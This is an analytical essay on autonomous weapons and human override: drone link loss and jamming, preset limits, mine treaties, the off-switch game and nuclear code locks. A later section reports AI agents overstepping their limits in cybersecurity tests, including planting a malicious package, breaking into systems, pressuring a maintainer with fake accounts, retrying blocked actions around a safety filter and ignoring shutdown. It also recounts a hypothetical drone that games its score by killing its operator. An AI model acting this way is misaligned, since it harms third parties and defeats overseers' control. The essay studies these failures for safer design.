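Cheap drones often have no effective programmed response to a lost link. According to Breaking Defense (2025), an ordinary remote-controlled drone that loses its signal crashes into the countryside. Jajcay explains that, to keep costs down, the first-person-view (FPV) drones that Ukrainian forces flew, which a pilot steers through video goggles, had no compass, satellite receiver or motion-based navigation. They could not fly home because they could not calculate their own position, and they could not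 really hover either. Crashing ends the attack, but it may leave a live explosive on the ground for someone else to find.

Another option is VGI-9's "cruise control", which a pilot can switch on when the signal starts to fail. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction so that the drone flies through the jammed area and the pilot can take over again on the other side. A person still chooses the target. But if the link does not come back, the drone keeps flying and will come down somewhere nobody chose. At 25 metres a second, it travels 1.5 km every minute.

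A drone that carries on after losing its link may finish attacking a truck that its pilot has already chosen, or it may start looking for trucks by itself. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

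That clause does not appear in the 2023 version. The change may matter less than it seems, because a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and under either version senior officials generally must approve such a weapon. The 2023 version also requires a weapon to stop or get new input if it cannot finish within its intended time and area. A weapon without a link cannot get new input, so it must stop. But this rule applies only when the weapon reaches its limits, which may be long after it has lost contact.

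For a fixed weapon, the best protection against a broken link is a person beside it who can shut it off by hand. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the old directive exempted supervised weapons from senior review only if they were in the same place as people. The new one extends the exemption to networked defences with nobody nearby. The supervisors of these weapons depend on a link, as a drone pilot does, and if the link fails while a weapon is in automatic mode, they can no longer supervise it.

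### What breaking off costs

Suppose an army launches 100 armed drones and the enemy jams 60 of them. If the jammed drones break off, only 40 attacks go ahead. If they carry on, all 100 do, but with a 5% error rate, three of the 60 jammed drones attack the wrong target and their operators can't call them off.

Carrying on therefore adds 57 correct attacks and three wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on what the three wrong attacks hit. They might hit burnt-out vehicles on an empty stretch of front line, or a bus near a town.

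An army could also let a jammed drone carry on only if its pilot had already chosen the target. Suppose that 20 of the 60 jammed drones had locked on before the link failed, and that 2% of those hit the wrong object. The other 40 would have to find their own targets, and 6.5% of them would hit the wrong object. The total is still three wrong attacks on average, with 0.4 from the drones that had locked on and 2.6 from the others.

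| Rule for jammed drones | Attacks | Wrong attacks that nobody could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Always break off | 40 | 0 |
| Carry on only if a person chose the target | 60 | 0.4 |
| Always carry on | 100 | 3 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one adds one wrong attack for every 50 extra attacks, while moving from the middle rule to the loosest adds one for about every 15. With these figures, most of the danger comes from letting the machine choose.

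An army whose drones always break off when jammed can still carry out 100 attacks if it launches 250 drones instead of 100. Jajcay puts the materials for one FPV sortie at about $500, so the extra 150 drones would cost $75,000, or $25,000 for each of the three wrong attacks avoided. This assumes that the army loses every jammed drone and that pilots make no mistakes. If pilots choose wrongly in 2% of the attacks they control, launching 250 drones leads to two wrong attacks and launching 100 leads to 3.8, so avoiding one costs about $42,000. That still seems cheap for a life, but the crews would spend more time in danger and some targets would escape before a drone got through.

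Both the number of jammed drones (60) and the error rate (5%) will change once the enemy learns the rule. If jammed drones break off, every additional jammer is worth buying, and at 90% jamming only ten attacks would go ahead. If they carry on, the enemy has more reason to spend money on decoys. If decoys raised the error rate to 20%, the three wrong attacks would become 12, although some of those would hit decoys.

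### What jamming did to drones in Ukraine

The most detailed loss figures come from the notes of Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with an FPV drone team in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. The drone hit its target and exploded in 43% of the team's sorties. Enemy jamming brought it down in 31%. Unannounced jamming by the team's own side accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%.

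If those groups don't overlap, interference of some kind caused 37 of every 57 failures, or about two-thirds. Jajcay thinks the enemy's share would have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying where jammers were almost certainly running. But his count leaves out missions the team declined because of interference, weather or technical faults. With those included, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30%. The 31% therefore excludes cases where jamming kept drones from taking off.

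Kateryna Bondar of CSIS collected figures less directly but from many more people, through dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The table compares the estimates.

| Drones | Success rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One team's FPV drones, 2024–25 | 43% | Jajcay's own count |
| Most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| FPV missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | The same interviews |
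| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | The same interviewees |

The last two rows are the main evidence that terminal guidance defeats jamming. CSIS concludes that terminal guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That matches the figures only if drones without it succeed about 20% of the time, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

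The interviewees agreed on these figures, but no one measured them in a trial. Some of the people CSIS interviewed make drones or guidance modules. Crews may also use guided drones on the targets that suit them best, such as a tank in the open. CSIS notes that a hit can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than striking a particular point on it. Other research from the front also has limits. Watling and Reynolds based *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, their report for the British think tank RUSI, on visits to several brigades, and they describe it as field notes rather than an academic study.

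Jajcay's count allows a rough check of the CSIS range. If guidance had saved every sortie his team lost to enemy jamming, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%, which is within that range. The gain from defeating jammers would have been smaller, because guidance can't help a drone that is jammed before its pilot has found a target. But guidance might also have saved some drones that pilots crashed or steered badly. A large improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

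Terminal guidance suits the way Russian forces protect valuable equipment. According to CSIS, they use portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, while Ukrainian software can lock on to a target from an average of about 1 km. A drone that locks on at 1 km and flies at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to arrive. The pilot can cancel the attack during the first 28 seconds, but not during the last 12, when the drone is within 300 metres of the jammer. The pilot gives up little control compared with letting the drone search an area alone, but could not stop the attack if a child ran into the road in those last 12 seconds.

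Few drones had this technology when Bondar did her research. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine put nearly two million drones on contract in 2024, of which only 10,000, or about one in 200, definitely used AI guidance. By the summer of 2026, both armies were using it on a large scale.

### A cable instead of a radio

Jamming pushed armies towards fibre-optic control as well as autonomy. Many drones in Ukraine now unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video back to the pilot and commands out to the drone. The link uses no radio signals, so jammers cannot disrupt it. Russia was the first to use fibre-guided FPV drones, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), which also notes that wire-guided weapons are not new.

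A fibre-optic drone is easier to keep under human control than a radio drone or one with no link. Its pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. An enemy would need access to the fibre or the control station to send it false orders, which is much harder than transmitting from a distance. Jajcay mentions that such a drone can land beside a road and wait for hours until a vehicle passes. An autonomous weapon left there would have to distinguish an army truck from a farmer's by itself, whereas the fibre lets a pilot make that decision.

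Use of the fibre has spread quickly. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as a whole as far less reliant on cable than Russia, which can also be true because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. In November 2026 a Ukrainian presidential adviser said that Russia had stepped up its use of fibre-optic Molniya drones on several parts of the front, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). A Molniya without any antenna had struck Zaporizhzhia that July, so the same airframe can evidently fly with or without a pilot in control.

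The cable can snag on an obstacle, and a drone that doubles back or circles may tangle it. Several pilots told Jajcay that they resisted using such drones. The drone also has to carry its spool, which limits its range and payload (dekoder, *Glasfaser-Drohne*, 2026). Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) describes a supplier offering longer spools in Russia, but this does not show that a drone can carry one for 100 km and still deliver a useful explosive.

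Price may limit the use of fibre-optic drones more than physics does. In mid-2025, Jajcay put the cost of a fibre-optic drone with 10 km of cable at about twice that of a similar radio drone. The Kyiv Independent later reported that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* attributes the rise to demand from data centres and reports that one Ukrainian firm faced a tenfold increase. Both sides import most of their cable from China. If fibre becomes too expensive or stops arriving, an army that has relied on it to keep pilots in control will have to choose again between radio links that can be jammed and more autonomy.

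Fibre also cannot help with long-range attacks. One operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone described a target more than 1,250 km away. Such drones have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Onboard computers help them navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, which does not require the drone to choose its own target. CSIS found that people still mostly steered the Lyutyi through its final approach, though Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators kept contact with it.

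Even a fibre-optic drone needs a set response to losing its link, because the fibre can break. If its designers have programmed it to search for targets when that happens, a cable caught on a branch could turn a piloted weapon into an autonomous one. The US directive on autonomous weapons may not cover fibre-optic drones without this search function, since it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones.

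### Limits set before launch

Limits on time, area, target type and number of attacks matter most when orders may not reach the weapon. These limits work together, because the risk depends on how many unintended targets the weapon comes across.

Suppose an area contains two civilian trucks per square kilometre, and a weapon mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a military one. If the weapon searches 3 square kilometres once, it passes about six civilian trucks and has roughly a 6% chance of a false match. The American munition LOCAAS was planned to search about 160 square kilometres. With the same software and the same density of trucks, a weapon searching that area would pass about 320 civilian trucks and make about three false matches.

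Watching for longer has a similar effect, even in a small area, because traffic moves. If the trucks in those 3 square kilometres change every half hour, a weapon that watches for nine hours will detect about 108 trucks and make about one false match on average. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from false matches but doesn't make them rarer.

Restricting the type of target reduces the number of other objects that the weapon can mistake for a target. A profile for large radar-guided missile launchers will match fewer civilian vehicles than one for trucks, but it still cannot show whether a launcher's crew is trying to surrender. Short time limits help because people have less time to change sides, flee or arrive.

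Scharre notes that the American directive's limit on area was new in 2023, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum. The limits have to match what commanders and operators intend, so a commander who intends a weapon to search 1,000 square kilometres can still comply with this rule.

### Torpedoes that miss and mines that expire

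For more than a century, governments have regulated weapons that nobody can call back. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids "torpedoes which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". It also forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.

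These rules cover lost-link behaviour, though they were written for weapons without communication links. They require a weapon to be built so that it stops being dangerous when a particular event occurs, but they don't require anyone to be able to recall it. A torpedo in 1907 ran in a straight line, so it was easy to tell when it had missed its mark. A modern homing torpedo can turn and search again after passing a ship, and the treaty doesn't specify whether it has then missed its mark. The same question arises for a drone that loses sight of one truck and looks for another.

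The rules for scattered landmines are more exact. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers "remotely-delivered" mines, which are those fired from artillery, rockets or similar weapons or dropped from aircraft. At least 90% of activated anti-personnel mines of this kind must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine 120 days after it lands.

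If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and just meets the standard, 1,000 will have failed to self-destruct after 30 days, and ten will still work after 120. The back-up therefore has to disable 99% of those 1,000. The treaty defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. This is a good choice because a battery runs down without a signal, so an enemy cannot stop it by jamming.

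The protocol is less strict about remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. It requires two features only "to the extent feasible": an effective way for the mines to destroy or neutralise themselves, and a back-up designed to deactivate them once they no longer serve their military purpose. It sets no failure rates for these mines. Even a mine that meets the stricter limits can kill a child during the thirty days before it expires. Most states have since joined a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

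The precedent is useful for autonomous drones because negotiators agreed on a number and a deadline that engineers can test. UN drafts on autonomous weapons also mention self-destruction and deactivation. Thirty days would be far too long for a drone that can cross a city in ten minutes, and any deadline has to come with a limit on where the drone can go until then.

### When the boundary moves

A drone can stay inside a permitted area only if its navigation system locates it correctly. If that system accepts a false satellite position 5 km west of the true one, the area where the drone will actually attack moves 5 km to the east. The drone can then attack a village that its operators had excluded, even if its software enforces the boundary perfectly.

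The other limits are harder to change in this way. Spoofing does not affect a time limit that runs on an internal clock, unless the weapon resets the clock from satellite signals. Limits set by the bombs and fuel on board are physical, so a radio signal cannot extend them. Decoys can defeat a limit on target type, but usually only where the enemy has placed them.

A weapon's position is harder to falsify when the weapon checks it against motion sensors or stored images of the ground. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that a drone had flown a three-mile test course without GPS and returned to its starting point. But motion sensors drift over time, and image matching gets harder in fog, in snow or over a town flattened by shelling.

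Military satellite navigation can improve too. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became more accurate in 2026, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite equipment. But interference may also improve within a year, and the commander who sets a boundary may not know whether a bomb's navigation can still resist it.

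If two position sources disagree, the weapon can stop or carry on, the same choice it faces when its link is cut. A commander can reduce the risk of carrying on by limiting the weapon's fuel or battery as well as the area where it may operate. A drone flying at 25 metres a second with four minutes of power can travel about 6 km in still air, so a false signal could not send it to a town 10 km away.

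## When a weapon departs from intent without being hacked

A weapon can attack a target its commander never intended even when its radio link works and no enemy has interfered with it. People tend to say that such a weapon "acted on its own", which can mean three different things. In a malfunction, a part or a program fails, and the weapon does something its designers did not build it to do. A weapon with a badly specified goal works as built, but its rules or training left out something people cared about. A weapon that resisted correction would behave in ways that kept its operators from stopping or changing it.

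| Departure from intent | Would a stop order work? | Where people have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Yes, unless the fault also affects the receiver or the firing circuit | Weapons of every age |
| Badly specified goal | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Weapons and general-purpose AI agents |
| Resistance to correction | Perhaps not | Theory and some tests of AI models, but no publicly documented weapon |

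In their general account of control, Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish a breakdown in the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening from a mismatch between the goals of one part of a system and those of the whole. They argue that either can make people lose some control, even when the machine is far from superintelligent.

A weapon doesn't need any intelligence to malfunction. In October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 men. In October 2007 a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. Early press reports speculated about a software fault, but the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical one.

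A badly specified goal led to a friendly-fire incident in February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The chaff had met the gun's criteria for a threat, and those criteria evidently did not rule out firing with a friendly battleship in the way. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also applied its criteria as written. Inspecting either weapon for broken parts would not have revealed the problem, because it was the criteria that had to change.

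Nobody has publicly documented a weapon that resisted its operators. A drone that continues its attack because jamming blocked the order to stop may look disobedient.

### Outside the training conditions

Software that learns from examples can end up with a bad goal even if nobody writes a bad rule. Engineers show a vision model thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it makes few mistakes on them. The model can do this using any feature that separates the labels. Suppose nearly all the pictures of missile launchers came from a desert and nearly all the pictures of civilian lorries came from towns. The model could score well by recognising sand. It would also score well on other pictures from the same collection, so testing it on those would not reveal the problem. The engineers may not discover it until the weapon mistakes a civilian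 lorry in the desert for a missile launcher.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. A typical classifier divides 100% among the labels it was trained on. If those are "tank", "truck" and "car", it has to fit a combine harvester into them, and might score it as 95% "tank". That score only compares the three labels and doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. Designers can add a check for unfamiliar pictures, but they have to decide where to set the threshold, and they can't collect examples of objects they haven't thought of.

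Wood and colleagues raise this worry about the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile. In an emergency, its software can lock on to stationary targets without an operator. Its developers trained the software on more than 800,000 frames, which would make about four to nine hours of video, depending on the frame rate. Wood and colleagues question whether less than ten hours is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside its targets. The comparison is slightly unfair, as they partly concede, because the developers probably chose the frames with care. A varied set of 800,000 images could teach a model more than a much longer film of a single valley. It is hard to judge the training set by its size without knowing which seasons, landscapes, angles and types of damage it covers.

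Testing can find some of these gaps, but battlefield conditions can combine in too many ways to test them all. If ten conditions matter, such as light, weather and the target's paint, and each has five settings, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations. At 1,000 trials a day, testing each combination once would take about 27 years.

Testers usually estimate a failure rate from a sample of trials. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 engagements, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and about 300,000 for a rate below one in 100,000. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but a simulator contains only the conditions its makers thought of.

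Even a correct estimate of a weapon's error rate may not apply to the next war. Suppose a weapon makes mistakes in 20% of foggy engagements and never in clear weather. If 1% of the trials took place in fog, testers would measure an error rate of 0.2%. In a winter campaign with fog half the time, the rate would be 10%, with the same software and no enemy deception. Commanders can reduce this risk by using the weapon only in conditions like those of the trials, but they need to know what the trials covered. Retraining the software to cope with fog may also change how it behaves in clear weather, in which case some of the earlier trial results would no longer apply.

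### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a drone with a badly specified goal. According to the news site Verdict, he said that trainers had been teaching the drone in simulation to find surface-to-air missiles, with a human operator approving each attack. Because the drone earned points for destroying missiles and the operator sometimes refused approval, Hamilton said, it "killed the operator". In Hamilton's telling, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower instead.

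The Society's summary, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied to his blog, described this as a simulated test, and the story spread around the world. On 2 June the Society added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. Hamilton said in a statement carried by Gizmodo, "We've never run that experiment", and added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

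The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but its arithmetic is sound. Suppose a simulated drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids three of the attacks. The drone gets 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it removes the operator and attacks every site. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the 100 to 50, so obeying scores higher. But the drone can still get 100 by cutting the radio link and attacking all ten sites. It would be better to give points only for approved attacks, because a dead or unreachable operator can't approve any. Even then, training could favour software that makes doubtful targets look convincing on the operator's screen.

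The designers of such a training run could also prevent the drone from learning anything from the operator's refusals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes related work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who treated human interruptions as a forced change in the machine's behaviour. When there were limits on how often people interrupted, some learning methods ended up with the same behaviour they would have learned without interruptions.

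The drone could learn the behavior Hamilton described only if the simulation allowed it to destroy the operator and the tower, and if it tried this often enough to learn that doing so raised its score. It could not learn this in a simulator that contained only missile sites, though it could still learn to ignore a refusal that lowered its score.

### The off-switch game

Most attempts to solve this problem adjust the score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied a machine that is uncertain what the score should be. In their model, the machine is designed to benefit a person but is uncertain how much an action is worth to that person, a quantity they call U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the person decide.

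A machine that decides alone can either act, which has an uncertain value U, or switch off, which has value 0. Its best choice is worth max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the average of U under the probabilities the machine assigns. If it defers to a person who knows U and chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because the person can choose case by case, while the machine must make one choice for all cases. Deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Keeping its off switch working then serves the machine's objective, even if nobody has programmed it to obey.

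Suppose that hitting a valid target is worth +10, hitting a civilian is worth −50, and not firing is worth 0. If a weapon calculates a 90% chance that its target is valid, firing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Referring the decision to a perfect operator, who approves every valid target and stops every attack on a civilian, raises the expected value to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The last column shows an operator who always stops attacks on civilians but also wrongly vetoes a tenth of valid targets.

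| Confidence that the target is valid | Fire without asking | Ask a perfect operator | Ask an operator who vetoes a tenth of valid targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 8.91 |

At 99% confidence, consulting an imperfect operator loses more than it gains by preventing rare mistakes, so the weapon does better by firing without asking. That becomes the better choice at about 98%. At 90%, asking would still be worthwhile even if the operator vetoed half of all valid targets.

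These results depend on the weapon's confidence being accurate. Suppose it is 99% confident in a type of terrain where it is right only 90% of the time. It will fire without asking and score 4 on average, when asking the imperfect operator would have scored 8.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that overrates its own judgement "will be difficult to correct", while one that underrates it will be ineffective. This is a serious problem for learned classifiers, because their confidence figures are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where a human check is most valuable.

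The results also depend on the penalty assigned to killing a civilian, which somebody would have to choose because it can't be derived mathematically. If the penalty is −100 instead of −50, firing at 99% confidence has an expected value of 8.9, almost exactly the same as asking the imperfect operator.

### Objections to the model

Even Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think machines should not always defer. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A weapon's operator is better informed than a toddler, but tired or overloaded operators approve bad targets and refuse good ones. If the operator in the weapon example approved everything, asking at 90% confidence would be worth 4, the same as firing at once. If the operator vetoed a tenth of valid targets and approved half of the civilian ones, asking would be worth 5.6.

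The model also assumes that asking the operator has no downside. Garber and colleagues keep this assumption in their own work, and credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results depend on it. If a tenth of valid targets escape while the operator decides, the effect is the same as if the operator had wrongly vetoed a tenth of them. A ship may be lost while its air-defence gun waits for an answer. For a drone looking for parked trucks, a minute's delay usually matters much less.

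Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop a different assumption, that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a program helps a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the program knows which version the deletion code is for. The new code crashes the old system, while the old code merely fails on the new one. If the program always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which version the code is for, and the average payoff is 1 point. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. The best policy therefore acts without asking the user half the time, even though the user reasons well and both want the same thing.

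Weapons and their operators often have different information. A drone's camera may show a vehicle in detail, while the operator may know that a truce has just begun. If the drone could send everything it had observed, the operator could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the operator only some more information, or allowing a little communication, sometimes makes the machine defer less under the best joint policy. If a weapon's software is designed to maximise a score shared with the operator, an army cannot assume that giving the operator a slightly better screen will make the weapon defer more.

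There are two further objections. In the original game, the machine can learn about U only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, investigate and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts the second objection, from the researcher Ryan Carey, that a machine with false beliefs about how rational people are, or what they value, may refuse correction even inside this framework. The machine's uncertainty helps only if it is of the right kind, which again has to come from training or from a designer.

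### General-purpose agents that left the test

The best recent evidence of machines pursuing a task past its intended limits comes from AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

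In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then restarted it from points in the record of the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. Its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped.

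Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which no permitted action could solve the task. An automated auditor simulated the model's surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively.

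As Anthropic accepts, these percentages don't predict how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor was searching for harmful behavior and the task was impossible. In every harmful run, the model had also written that something about its surroundings was fake, which was true in this case. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any single rate.

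The assessment partly supports the point about unfamiliar conditions. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects this may bias its models towards concluding they are in one whenever they are unsure. Its tests before release had never combined mixed evidence about whether a situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It released a version without that training, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving out the training a mistake.

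Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents. It attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, which makes them closer to a badly specified goal than to resistance. Mythos 5 came nearer to resistance in a follow-up experiment, where it often responded to a safety filter blocking its actions by trying similar ones in a slightly different form, which the filter also blocked. There is also reason to worry about supervising a machine by reading its explanations. A monitoring program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

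In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

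*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that some tested models have also not complied with shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether further training will make this rarer. *The Veto Variable* describes AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference can make it stable and self-correcting, but finds that no result yet settles the question.

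### How much of this applies to weapons

Software can resist an override only if it represents the override, can take an action that affects it, and has been trained or programmed in a way that favours that action. A drone that follows a patch of pixels meets none of these conditions, so although it can hit the wrong truck, it cannot plan to stop its pilot from cancelling the attack. Mythos 5 could write programs, open accounts and work for many hours, so we can infer very little about a Phalanx gun from its behaviour. Wood and colleagues' warning against carrying criticisms from one kind of military AI to another applies fully here.

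For simple weapons, the off-switch game is more useful as a design exercise than as a forecast. The designers of a tracking drone, not the drone itself, decide when it must consult its operator. The game shows which figures they need: how often the software is right, how often the operator is wrong, and how damaging a delay would be. They could require less confidence for firing at an isolated radar than at a vehicle in a town. But they should hesitate to let any confidence figure replace the operator until they have tested it in the conditions where the weapon will be used.

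The evidence from AI agents matters more for weapons whose software plans or learns from a score. Wood and colleagues describe Centaur, a system from the German company Helsing that took full control of a Gripen E fighter in a trial against a piloted Gripen. It learned through reinforcement learning, the same general method of training by points as in Hamilton's story. Helsing says the system can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The trial shows that weapon developers already train software in simulated worlds, where a scoring mistake or a missing condition can shape what the software does in a real aircraft, though it does not suggest that Centaur would resist a pilot. The Russian freelancers who wanted a small language model aboard each drone were working more directly towards agents.

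A person on board supervised Centaur. In such an aircraft, a switch that physically disconnects the software works regardless of what the software has learned, as long as the pilot has time to use it. An uncrewed weapon would need a separate timer or a small proven program that the learned software could not alter, even through an update.

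## Who holds the override: commanders, governments and suppliers

Several parties may claim the right to set such a timer or approve such an update. The soldier who launches a drone wants to be able to call it off. The commander wants it to obey even if the enemy captures that soldier. The head of government wants to keep the commander from starting a war. A state that exports weapons may want to stop a customer from using them against an ally, and a software company may object to some uses.

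A stop code kept by an exporter as a safeguard also gives a foreign government a way to disarm the buyer in the middle of a war. Codes are also easier to steal when more people hold them. If five parties hold a stop code and each has a 2% chance of losing it to an enemy in a given year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them will.

Few of these parties could stop an attack that has already begun.

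| Who | Source of their power | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a live link or a hand on the switch | The stop command | During an attack |
| Head of government | A code the weapon needs before it can arm | Before launch |
| Exporting state | Spare parts, software and data | Over weeks or years |
| Communications company | The connection | At any moment, for everyone in an area |
| Supplier of an AI model | Contract terms and the training of new versions | At the next contract or delivery |

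### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known technical veto is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside an American nuclear weapon that blocks part of the arming process until somebody enters the right code. Early locks used four digits. Later ones used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts, according to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who has collected the public record on them. Someone with five attempts at a six-digit code would have a five-in-a-million chance of guessing it.

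The United States adopted the locks mainly because it had placed nuclear weapons with its allies. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe to see how well Americans were guarding the weapons. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the tour, later recalled seeing allied jets loaded with American bombs and a single American soldier guarding them with a rifle. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO's forces in June 1962.

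A PAL protects against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally that seizes a bomb, but not against a bad order from a president, who has the authority to have the weapon unlocked. It also does nothing after launch, since the United States cannot recall its nuclear missiles or destroy them in flight.

Officers worried that a lock would stop them from firing when they had to. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nobody would be without it in a war. The Air Force has denied this. Britain's submarine crews need no such code from London to launch, partly because they must be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government. Britain therefore relies more on the loyalty of its officers.

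### Why cheap weapons are harder to lock

The US government counted 3,748 warheads in its nuclear stockpile in September 2023. Ukraine's drone contracts for 2024 averaged about 5,500 drones a day, which is more than the entire US warhead stockpile.

An army could put a lock on every drone, and the Ukrainian targeting module VGI-9 already requires a PIN. Getting the codes to the right people is harder. Giving each drone its own code limits the damage when an enemy captures a crew, but a unit under fire then needs the correct list. If headquarters sends codes only on request, it needs a working link to the front.

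A lock is also less effective on a drone than on a nuclear bomb, because it protects the drone's software and targeting module better than the weapon itself. A thief cannot easily rebuild a nuclear bomb's trigger, but anyone who captures a small drone can replace its flight computer with another cheap one, or remove the explosive and use it elsewhere.

Codes that expire might be a reasonable compromise. If a drone needed a new code each week, captured drones would soon become harder to use, but a unit that lost contact with headquarters for more than a week would lose the use of its own drones. Like a PAL, the code would control only whether the drone could start its mission.

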